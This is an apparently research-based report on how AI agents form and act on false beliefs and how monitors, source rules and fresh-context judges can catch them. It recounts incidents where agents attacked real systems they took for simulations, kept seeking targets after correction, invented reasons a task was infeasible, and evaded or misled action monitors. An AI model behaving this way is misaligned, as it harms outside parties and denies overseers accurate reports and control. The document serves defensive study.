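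Software can detect some silent failures. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived rules from normal tool results, for example that a price is always positive or that a reply repeats the requested order number. When a result broke a rule, the monitor left it in place, added a warning that described the problem, and listed other tools the agent could use. On tasks with deliberately corrupted results, four models completed 28.1% with the monitor and 10.9% without it.

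The list of alternatives apparently made the difference. A warning without it was no better than no warning, and adding it back raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. On 114 tasks with no corruption, the monitor turned five failures into successes but caused five other tasks to fail. It also missed many unfamiliar faults, detecting about 46% of those modelled on real incidents. For one of the models, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers but only six of 27 in plausible text.

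### What agents do when they learn the truth

Detecting a false belief helps only if the agent then changes course. When Mythos 5 had proof that its target was real, it stopped the original upload but sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic saw a stronger version of this in the internal research model. When the evidence that its targets were real was unambiguous, that model never attacked them, but it kept the same aim and always began searching for simulated ones.

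Corrections about permission also worked better when they were explicit. After the notice that access was not permitted, Claude Opus 4.7's remaining activity on the company's website was nearly all reading. A firmer prohibition in a user message stopped that too. The user message differed from the notice in both wording and source, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Even a clear correction can fade quickly, as the scope reminders given to Mythos 5 did within three turns. An old reminder was still better than none, because without one the model never stopped. A developer who corrects an agent at the start of a long task should therefore repeat the correction just before any step that could do harm.

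A check that blocks a step does not depend on the agent remembering anything. In Voroshilov's simulation, a manager pressed the agent to reach more people, and its instructions did not say who was eligible. It emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. When each message was checked before sending, the agent still tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run, but none of those messages got through. The drawbacks were that the agent kept making attempts that the system refused and, in two runs, emailed nobody, not even the 14 people who were eligible.

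An agent also needs an acceptable option when a check fails. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments, a list of alternative tools provided one. When no alternative exists, the agent has to be able to stop. Anthropic let its internal research model exit without penalty for a valid reason. This worked every time when the model had just lost its target, but less often once it was debating whether the internet was real. The exit therefore seems to work best when the agent receives it before it starts looking for another way to continue.

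An agent's claim that a task can't be done should be checked like any other, for instance by testing whether the target is really unreachable. Among the episodes of biased reasoning that Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training, 19% involved the model inventing a reason to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

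## Source constraints: limiting what an agent may treat as evidence

A grounding check is only as reliable as the source it uses. Source constraints apply before the check. They limit which inputs an agent may treat as evidence and set which input takes precedence when two conflict.

### Four ways to constrain an agent's sources

An online shop's refund agent can query the order database, search the shop's policy documents, browse the web and read customers' emails. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and that a staff member has already approved a refund.

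A list of permitted sources specifies which inputs can settle each kind of question. For deliveries, it might contain only the order database and the courier's tracking service. The agent still reads a customer's email to find out what the customer wants, but the email cannot establish that the parcel is lost. Developers can put the list in the agent's instructions, which relies on the model to follow it, or build it into the tools, for example with a search tool that covers only the policy documents. With either method, if a search finds nothing, the agent can still answer from what the model learned in training unless the harness rejects every claim that lacks a supporting passage.

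Permitted sources can disagree, so the agent also needs a ranking, which Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy. For example, the order database might list the parcel as "in transit" while the courier lists it as delivered yesterday. The shop could rank the courier first on deliveries and its own database first on payments. A single ranking would be simpler, but it would put the wrong source first for either deliveries or payments.

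Labels record who produced each item, when, and through which tool. For example, "Refund approved" would carry the label "customer's email, 3 December". Any conclusion the agent draws from the email should keep that label, or the next summary may present the customer's claim as the agent's own finding. Because models often judge who wrote a text by its style instead of its label, the harness should enforce the labels too. It could refuse to send money unless the approval has a staff label, even if the agent believes the refund was approved.

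The last constraint limits what the agent may write to memory. Here, the agent could save "refund approved" only after finding the approval in the staff system.

### When written signs contradict observation

Several HalluWorld levels contain notice-boards or signposts with false information. Liu and colleagues score answers by the rule that the agent's own observations override the signs. They report that models consistently gave more weight to written claims than to what they had observed. In one level, a signpost carries three false statements about a room the agent can see, and even strong models partly followed it.

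The error rates by model are less consistent. One group of levels uses the chain of effects described earlier, in which the agent opens a gate that stays open. One version has no notice-board, another has an accurate one, and a third has one that falsely states that the gate will lock again.

| Model | No board | Accurate board | False board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
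| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.8% | 46.1% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 31.2% | 31.2% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| o4-mini | 51.2% | 45.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

A false board led to more errors than no board in eight of the 15 model configurations tested, including all four with Claude models, but to fewer errors in the other seven. The results therefore don't show that models generally believe the board over their own observations. The false-board level also contains a correct annotation, which may have helped some of those seven, and the board contradicts a rule the model has to infer rather than something it can see directly. Opus 4.6 did worse with an accurate board than with none, so Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning even when they are true.

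In another level, the agent tours seven zones, and later signposts contradict what it saw earlier. GPT-5.5 got 8.0% of the questions wrong, Opus 4.6 12.8% and GPT-4o-mini 50.9%. Some of these errors may be memory lapses, since a long tour is hard to remember even without false signs.

The chess test isolates the effect better for strong models. They could see the board on most questions, and in one condition they also received a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped. Adding the notation raised GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. On questions about the results of possible moves, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 1.0% to 9.0%. These models could read the board almost perfectly, so the false notation probably caused most of the additional errors. Some weaker models made fewer errors with the notation, and GLM-5's error rate fell from 56.9% to 47.4%.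 Notation with only two pieces out of place is still mostly right, so it may help a model that reads the board badly.

An agent can also weigh sources by their accuracy instead of ranking them strictly. In three other levels, a notice-board gives the signposts' accuracy as 80%, 50% or 20%. Suppose a signpost answers a yes-or-no question and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. At 80% accuracy, its answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. At 50%, the answer is worthless. At 20%, it is as informative as at 80%, because the agent can believe the opposite. An agent that ignored every unreliable source would lose this information about rooms it had not seen. Developers use rankings partly because the accuracy of real sources is rarely known.

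### Restricted sources in legal work

Legal answers depend on sources that exist, are in force and apply to the case. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Fifteen of the combinations shared a set of tools and a preferred order for using them. An agent that knows an article's number should look up the exact text, and otherwise it should search an index of statutes. Web search is a fallback for failed searches and for material that the index covers poorly, such as local regulations, new policies and foreign law.

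Three of the errors in the study's classification show what such constraints can and cannot prevent:

- An agent cites Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. An exact lookup would expose the invention.
- An agent uses a local regulation to override a national statute. A ranking of legal sources would prevent this.
- An agent cites Article 1062 as the rule on joint marital debts, when it governs joint marital property. The source is real and permitted, so only a comparison of the claim with the text would catch the error.

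The best combination of model and design, Gemini 3.1 Pro alternating reasoning with tool calls, had at least one hallucination in 89.0% of its runs. Every combination made legal errors in at least 87.5% of runs. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the right answer contained at least one legal error. A lawyer who relied on the reasoning would therefore often be misled even when the conclusion was correct.

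Zhou and colleagues count 27 kinds of error, including omitted exceptions, skipped steps and redundant tool calls, so these rates do not measure how often agents invent statutes. They also chose hard questions, and among those with a fixed answer they kept only the ones that six other models had failed on all four attempts. An AI judge looked for each kind of error, so even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the total. If the judge made 20 independent checks on each run, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of flawless runs would count as hallucinated (1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33).

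The constraints were also loose. The instructions told agents to answer directly when general knowledge or basic legal principles were enough, so agents could use the model's memory as a source. In two of the designs, an agent that ran out of steps had to answer from whatever it had found. All 15 agents with the shared tools could fall back on the web, so the results don't measure how much a strict source list would help.

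The LawThinker design adds a separate stage for checking the statutes an agent has found. With GPT-5.4, 90.0% of its runs contained a legal error, compared with 90.3% for the design that alternates reasoning with tool calls. On average, a run contained 27.9% of the applicable kinds of legal error, compared with 30.2%. Giving an agent the right texts and a stage for checking them evidently does not ensure that it applies them correctly.

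### Rules for memory

A false entry in memory can mislead every session that reads it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing division, recommends checks at the point where an agent is about to save something:

1. Compare the new statement with a reference text, and use a second model to judge important or complex claims. AWS warns against asking the model that wrote a statement how sure it is.
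2. Save the result of the check and a confidence score with the entry, so that later readers can see what it rests on.
3. Mark outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves a record of how an error entered and spread.
4. When a check detects a hallucination, flag everything the agent saved in that session for review and alert the other agents that use the same memory.

Under these rules, the entry "Backup verified" in the earlier example would have included its evidence, a 20-byte file, and the agent in the later session might have detected the problem.

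As in any grounding check, the reference text should contain tool results and users' messages but leave out the agent's own conclusions.

Flagging a whole session puts true entries under review and does not by itself find false conclusions that later sessions drew from the bad entry. Labels could solve this if each conclusion listed the entries it relied on. The system could then trace the conclusion that a missing customer had never existed back to the backup claim, and flag both.

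AWS's advice is for users of its own products and includes no test results. It also relies on a language model to decide whether to add a new memory to an old one, replace the old one or skip the new one. That model can make mistakes too, so it helps that the system keeps the old entry.

### What a restriction costs

Restricting sources prevents some errors but leaves some questions unanswered. In a hypothetical example, an agent with open web access answers 100 questions and gets 85 right and 15 wrong. A second agent, which may use only an approved collection of documents, gets 67 right and 3 wrong, and declines the other 30.

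Count each right answer as 1 point, each declined question as 0 and each error as a loss of *c* points. The open agent scores 85 − 15*c* and the restricted agent 67 − 3*c*. The restricted agent is better when

67 − 3*c* > 85 − 15*c*, or *c* > 1.5

| Cost of an error | Open agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 52 |

An error about a restaurant's opening hours may do less harm than 1.5 right answers do good, while an invented statute in a court filing probably does far more harm.

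The same result follows from the penalty rule for guesses. If the two agents do equally well on the 70 questions that both answer, the open agent must get 18 of the other 30 right and 12 wrong. The restriction therefore makes an agent decline questions that the open agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Answering them is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) the credit for a correct answer.

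The restriction works in this example because the questions it leaves unanswered are harder than average. If gaps in the approved collection instead made the agent decline 30 questions at random, it would lose 25.5 right answers on average to avoid 4.5 errors. The restriction would then be worthwhile only if avoiding one error mattered more than losing about 5.7 right answers. Developers should therefore check which questions a restricted agent declines, as well as how many.

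Declining can also have a downside, such as a person having to take over. If an agent loses *d* points for each question it declines, the restricted agent is better only when *c* is greater than 1.5 + 2.5*d*. At *d* = 0.4, the limit rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

A compromise is to use the approved collection first, search more widely only when it has no answer, and label any answer from the wider search. The user then gets all 85 right answers and knows that the 30 labelled answers are right only 60% of the time.

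Source constraints depend on the agent recognising when its documents are insufficient. In HalluWorld, GPT-5.5 did this far less reliably with long terminal logs than in small gridworlds. An instruction to answer only from the supplied documents may therefore fail when there are many of them, because the agent can mistake a related passage for an answer.

### When the false statement is in the instructions

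In Anthropic's four incidents, the false statement about internet access came from the developer's instructions, the source that agents normally trust most. A list of permitted sources would have included those instructions, and an accurate label would have attributed them to the developer. A ranking with instructions at the top would have let the error override any contrary evidence the agent found.

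In July, Anthropic suggested two changes to the prompts. Telling the models that they did have internet access might have changed how they treated real systems, and clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. Correcting the models' belief about internet access is probably not enough by itself, given how Mythos 5 behaved at AISI, where it was intentionally given access.

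A false instruction does not make the mistake inevitable, either. Anthropic later showed several models the transcripts of the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, with the false statement still in place, and asked whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that they were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers, while Mythos 5 did so in at most about 22%. Mythos 5.1 could evidently give the observations in the transcripts more weight than the instruction, though it might do worse during its own task than when answering a direct question about another model's transcript.

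One solution is to rank sources separately for facts and for permissions. A developer can decide what an agent may do, but cannot make a network closed by describing it as closed. On a question of fact, an instruction is testimony from someone who is usually well informed but can be mistaken. These hypothetical cases show how the two rankings would work together:

| Instruction | Observation | What the agent should believe | What it should do |
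|---|---|---|---|
| "The settings file is in 'backup'." | A current listing shows it only in "app" | The file is in "app" | Use that file and mention the difference |
| "You have no internet access. Attack the practice machines." | An outside website responds with a genuine certificate | The internet is probably reachable | Leave outside systems alone and report the problem |
| "This is the live database. Do not change it." | The customers have obviously invented names | It may be a practice copy | Still change nothing |
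| "Email only the clients on this list." | A web page states that all clients have agreed to be contacted | The page contains this statement | Email only those on the list |

In these cases, an observation can narrow what the agent is allowed to do but never widen it. Permission to attack simulated machines no longer applies once there is serious doubt that they are simulated. Opus 4.7 instead treated observations as permission when it took the real company to be in scope because its site was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched.

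The statement "You have no internet access" also implies a limit, because even if it is false, it shows that the developer did not intend the agent to use the internet. Similarly, an employee who is told that the door to the neighbouring office is locked, and then finds it open, has not been given permission to go in.

An observation should overrule an instruction on a matter of fact only if the observation would be hard to explain if the instruction were true. Text that somebody else wrote rarely meets this test, since a web page can describe a server as simulated whether or not it is. HalluWorld can treat observation as the final authority because its software guarantees that what the agent sees is accurate. Real tools do not guarantee this, and a developer may know that a convincing website is a replica when the agent cannot tell.

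Stopping at every discrepancy would make an agent useless, because instructions are often slightly out of date. The misplaced settings file needs only a brief mention in the final report. The agent should stop when its permission depends on the disputed fact or when the next step would be hard to undo.

A separate safeguard can enforce the limits on permission, but it may rely on the same mistaken premise as the agent. Anthropic tested a classifier that its coding agent uses to review each action before it runs. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and that the classifier was instructed not to block intended exercise activity.

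Developers can help an agent distinguish facts from permissions by separating them in its instructions. Instead of "You have no internet access", they could write, "We believe this network is closed. Only the machines listed below are in scope. If you reach anything else, stop and report it." If the first sentence turned out to be false, the other two would still apply.

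## Contradiction monitors: detecting claims that cannot all be true

A ranking of sources can settle a conflict only after the conflict has been detected. Contradiction monitors look for claims, observations or internal signals that cannot all be true. In the backup example, the agent's claim "Backup verified" contradicted the file's size of 20 bytes, which is too small to hold a customer database.

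### What a contradiction proves

If several claims cannot all be true, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Suppose an agent writes that a settings file is in "app" and ten steps later that it is in "backup". Either claim could be wrong, or both could be, since the file might be in a third folder. The agent needs more evidence to find out, such as a new directory listing. If somebody moved the file between the two steps, both claims could have been true when the agent made them, so a monitor has to compare claims about the same moment.

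A set of claims can be contradictory even if every pair of them is consistent. Suppose nobody adds records to a database, and a log records that it began with 500 entries, that the agent deleted 200, and that it now holds 500. Any two of these claims can be true, but not all three. A monitor that compares two claims at a time will miss the contradiction, while one that keeps a running count will catch it.

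Consistency does not show that claims are true. Once the agent's summary recorded a verified backup, all its later statements agreed with that record. An agent that reasons carefully from a false premise may contradict itself less than a careless agent that starts from a true one.

Monitors can look for contradictions in several places:

| Comparison | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several samples from the same context | Ten answers name three different folders | An error the model makes every time |
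| Two steps of one run | "No budget given", then "you set a limit of 500 euros" | A false premise that every step shares |
| A claim and an observation | "Backup verified" and a 20-byte file | A fault in the tool that supplied the observation |
| An answer during the run and one in a fresh context | Mythos 5 treated 1% of its tool results as signs of the real internet, while fresh copies judged 79% to come from real systems | An error the model makes in any context |
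| Words and activations | The model calls a checkout page simulated, but its activations seem to represent a real one | Anything the reading tool cannot detect |

### How software detects a contradiction

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Swapping the texts can change the result, because "The agent deleted 300 current customers" implies "The agent deleted some records", but the second doesn't imply the first. To compute semantic entropy, researchers therefore group two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other.

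The following log adapts an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), with the agent's reasoning added as step 3:

1. The agent looks up order 4821. The result gives the return status as "not shipped".
2. It looks up the returns policy, which allows a refund only after the shop has received the item.
3. It writes, "The customer has sent the item back, so a refund is due."
4. It calls the refund tool.

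An entailment model should report a contradiction when the premise is the result of step 1 and the hypothesis is "The customer has sent the item back." The policy in step 2 is neutral because it does not mention what this customer did. Step 4 contains no sentence to compare, so the monitor has to write out the call's assumption that the shop has received the item.

The monitor in the original example uses a rule instead. It keeps a list of established facts and requires a return status of "received" before any refund. The status is "not shipped", so the monitor blocks the call. The agent may still have been right about the customer, who may have posted the parcel an hour ago. The courier's records could show whether that happened.

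Rules like this are dependable, but they cover only the conditions somebody has written down. A language model acting as a judge can compare any text in the log, but it may report conflicts that do not exist. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) allows its judge to report an error only if it quotes exactly both the wrong content and the earlier text or instruction it conflicts with. A text search can confirm that the quotes appear in the log, but not that they conflict. The requirement also makes omissions hard to report, since an agent that never opened a file leaves no text about it to quote.

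A contradiction is not always dangerous. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the written reasoning of self-driving models with the paths they plan. In 26 of 100 cases, the reasoning was inconsistent with the path, but only nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, so at least 17 of the inconsistent cases had safe paths.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly resampling detects errors that a model makes every time. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and used an entailment model to compare all 16 answers. If all 16 meant the same thing, they classed the error as self-consistent.

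The team then tested how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. On errors that varied between samples, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two question sets. On self-consistent errors it was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC can fall below chance because an error that never varies has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so the measure ranks it as safer than right answers that vary in a few samples.

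Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. A model that makes the same error with probability 0.95 will repeat it in all ten samples about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, stayed about as common or increased slightly.

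A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model and combined two probes, one on each model's activations. When the probes were tested on the kind of questions they were trained on, this raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

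Part of the gain may come from the second model being better, not just different. When the much larger Qwen2.5-72B read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activations. But the second model does not have to be stronger to help, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still improved the result slightly, from 0.825 to 0.845.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

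An agent that knows where its error began can return to that point instead of patching the consequences. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a different team from the one behind HalluWorld, tested whether models can find it. Their benchmark contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of the runs end in a wrong answer. The responsible step is

*t*\* = min {*t* : *y*(τ) ≠ *y*₀ and *y*(τ₍ₜ₎) = *y*₀}

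where *y*(τ) is the answer the run reached, *y*₀ is the right answer, and τ₍ₜ₎ is the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps redone. In words, it is the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. A false statement that did not affect the result does not count, even if it came first.

Thirteen models each read the complete runs, decided whether each contained a hallucination, and named the responsible step. The table gives the share of hallucinated runs in which they named the right one:

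| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of 5 proprietary models | Average of 8 open models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% | 17.0% | 7.4% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 11.6% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| All types | 41.1% | 35.7% | 10.9% | 8.7% |

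Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tool use but scored only 19.4%. Tool errors include calling the wrong tool, passing a tool the wrong value, and not calling a required tool. Many of these errors leave no contradiction in the text. For example, if an agent never looks up a price, the log contains no price that could conflict with its guess.

The models were not much better at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination at all. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 70.6%, but a monitor that flagged every run as containing a hallucination would have been right 64% of the time.

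GPT-5 did worse on long runs, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing it the run one step at a time, and stopping at the first error it reported, raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%. But this used more than three times as many tokens and made GPT-5 slightly worse at deciding whether a run contained an error.

These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues removed the easiest cases by having four models judge every candidate run and discarding the runs on which all four agreed. The task is also hard for people, since the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 78% of cases. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

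### When to leave the agent alone

Agents correct some errors without help, so an alarm can interrupt an agent that was about to recover. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used desktop applications and websites. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site.

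The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%). The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but different agents performed the two sets, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the earlier correction, or some types of error may simply be easier to correct.

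Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

A simple rule shows how these rates affect the decision to intervene. Let *r* be the chance that the agent will recover, *W* the cost of leaving it with an error it will not correct, and *I* the cost of interrupting an agent that would have recovered. If interventions always work, intervening is worthwhile when

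(1 − *r*)*W* > *rI*, or *W*/*I* > *r*/(1 − *r*)

An uncorrected error has to do at least 1.2 times as much harm as a needless interruption at the desktop rate, but only half as much at the web rate. The rule holds only if waiting does no harm while the agent recovers. Before a deletion or a payment, a monitor should not wait, because recovering two steps later would be too late.

Duan and colleagues also built a system to predict, when an agent made an error, whether it would recover. Depending on the agent, the system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that remained uncorrected, and about 70% of its warnings were right. But the team did not intervene after the warnings, so the study does not show whether outside help would have corrected those errors.

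An agent that finds an error may still fail to correct it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten command-line agents, which almost always checked their finished work. When a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found.

A mistake can keep influencing an agent that has recognised it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Even when they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, many did worse with it than without it, though the Nemotron models sometimes did better. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of the replays where the summary included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 similarly addressed the summary's contradictory statements in its reasoning and then attacked anyway.

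Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that an agent or tool had flagged a problem in 29 of them. Agents typically responded by changing their next action but keeping the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. No response fully removed the error, though this finding partly reflects the study's design, which recorded only errors that contributed to the final failure. Still, the partial repairs suggest that a monitor should tell the agent which belief is false, not just prompt it to try again.

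### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's false beliefs. Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to flag suspicious actions after they happen, and a filter then reviews the flags. It flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

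Removing the reasoning does not always help. With the reasoning included, the same monitor would have caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because the reasoning described the harm. Given only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and examine any action that either version flags. This would also combine the false alarms of both versions, and a developer could not estimate from transcripts of attacks how many there would be in ordinary work.

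Experiments with factual questions suggest that the effect depends on the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers from Qwen3-8B, of which only 23% were right. The shares below follow from their published results:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
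|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judge accepted answers more readily when it saw the reasoning. The stronger one found more errors but also rejected many more right answers. However, when the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the judges, even the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

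### Judging in a fresh context

One remedy is to have a model judge the agent's actions in a new context, without the agent's conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn. On software fixes, a model's ratings separated working from failing code with an AUC of 0.99 in a new context. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in the next turn and to 0.89 in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files when they judged it in their own conversation rather than in a new context.

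The bias depended more on where the action appeared in the conversation than on who was said to have written it. Telling a model in a new context that it had written the code caused little bias. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias, which was strongest for actions the model had produced itself. A developer who tests a monitor on another model's actions may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions.

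*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related blind spot, in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors in text from elsewhere. The blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made the models more likely to correct it, so they were evidently capable of correcting some of these errors without further information.

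A new context helped less when the reviewer had to find unknown errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the originals, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed them either in the original session or in a new one. Its F1 was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, not a significant difference. The reviewer in the new session also lacked the original request, which may have hidden some of the benefit. A new context can remove a model's reluctance to criticise its own work, but it does not add knowledge the model lacked.

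Two reviews in new sessions by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Song therefore could not tell whether the gain came from using different models or from using a better reviewer.

The same model can also catch more errors by looking for new evidence than by giving another opinion. *VeriHarness* (2026) compares several runs of the same task. One context investigates the claims on which the runs disagree, and a separate context challenges the claims they all share. The main weakness of resampling is that it misses errors made in every run, which a targeted search or calculation in this second check can expose.

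Fresh contexts look promising for cases like Mythos 5's, but several questions remain open. The fresh copies that recognised real systems mostly judged results from the real internet, so we don't know how often they would mistake simulated results for real ones. They also judged past results, so we don't know whether their verdicts would have changed the agent's behaviour during the attack. It is also hard to decide what to show the judge. A judge that reads the agent's summary may adopt the agent's false belief, while one that sees single tool results may not know what the agent has permission to do. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, but this is an AI annotator's opinion of old transcripts, not a test with a judge in place.

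### Why most alarms can be false

As with checks against documents, most alarms are false when errors are rare enough. Suppose an agent acts on a false belief in 10 of a run's 1,000 steps. A monitor detects 80% of the false beliefs and wrongly flags 5% of the other steps.

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 10 | 8 |
| No false belief | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57.5 |

Only eight of about 58 alarms (14%) are true, and the monitor still misses two false beliefs. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% (8/990) for at least half of the alarms to be true.

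Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm only makes the agent list a folder or reload a page, the run grows by about 6%, a small increase in return for eight chances to correct a false belief. A developer could also reserve human review for alarms on irreversible steps. If 20 of the 1,000 steps are irreversible, the monitor would raise only about one false alarm on them.

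A second monitor can filter the alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm 6.4 of the eight true alarms but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 false ones. About 72% of the remaining alarms would then be true, but the two monitors together would miss more false beliefs than the first alone. This calculation assumes independent mistakes, and two monitors that read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same ones.

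### Internal signals as alarms

Alarms could be based on an agent's activations rather than on what it writes. The natural language autoencoder found signs of a real environment in Mythos 5's activations, and an alarm based on those signs would have gone off 44 times during the attack.

The signal's false-alarm rate is unknown. If it were 5%, a signal that appears in 19% of false beliefs would raise about two true alarms and 50 false ones over the same 1,000 steps. If the signal were equally common in real simulations, it would carry no information.

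The autoencoder can also confabulate. In its search for rationalization, Anthropic counted only signals that recurred over several runs of the tool. This filters out confabulations that vary between runs, but not those the tool produces every time.

Probes are better candidates for alarms because developers can measure their errors on labelled examples before using them. The probes that Aghzal and colleagues trained on a small web agent often warned of an invalid action before the agent had written it, early enough to prevent it. But probes can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, single-model probes detected self-consistent errors with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.69 to 0.79 on a different set. Developers would therefore need to remeasure an alarm's error rates for each new kind of task.

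These error rates make an internal signal too unreliable to justify blocking an action or to prove what a model believes, but the signal could still prompt a check of the outside world. For example, if an agent wrote that a website was simulated while a probe suggested otherwise, the harness could pause the next action and ask a person to check who owns the site.
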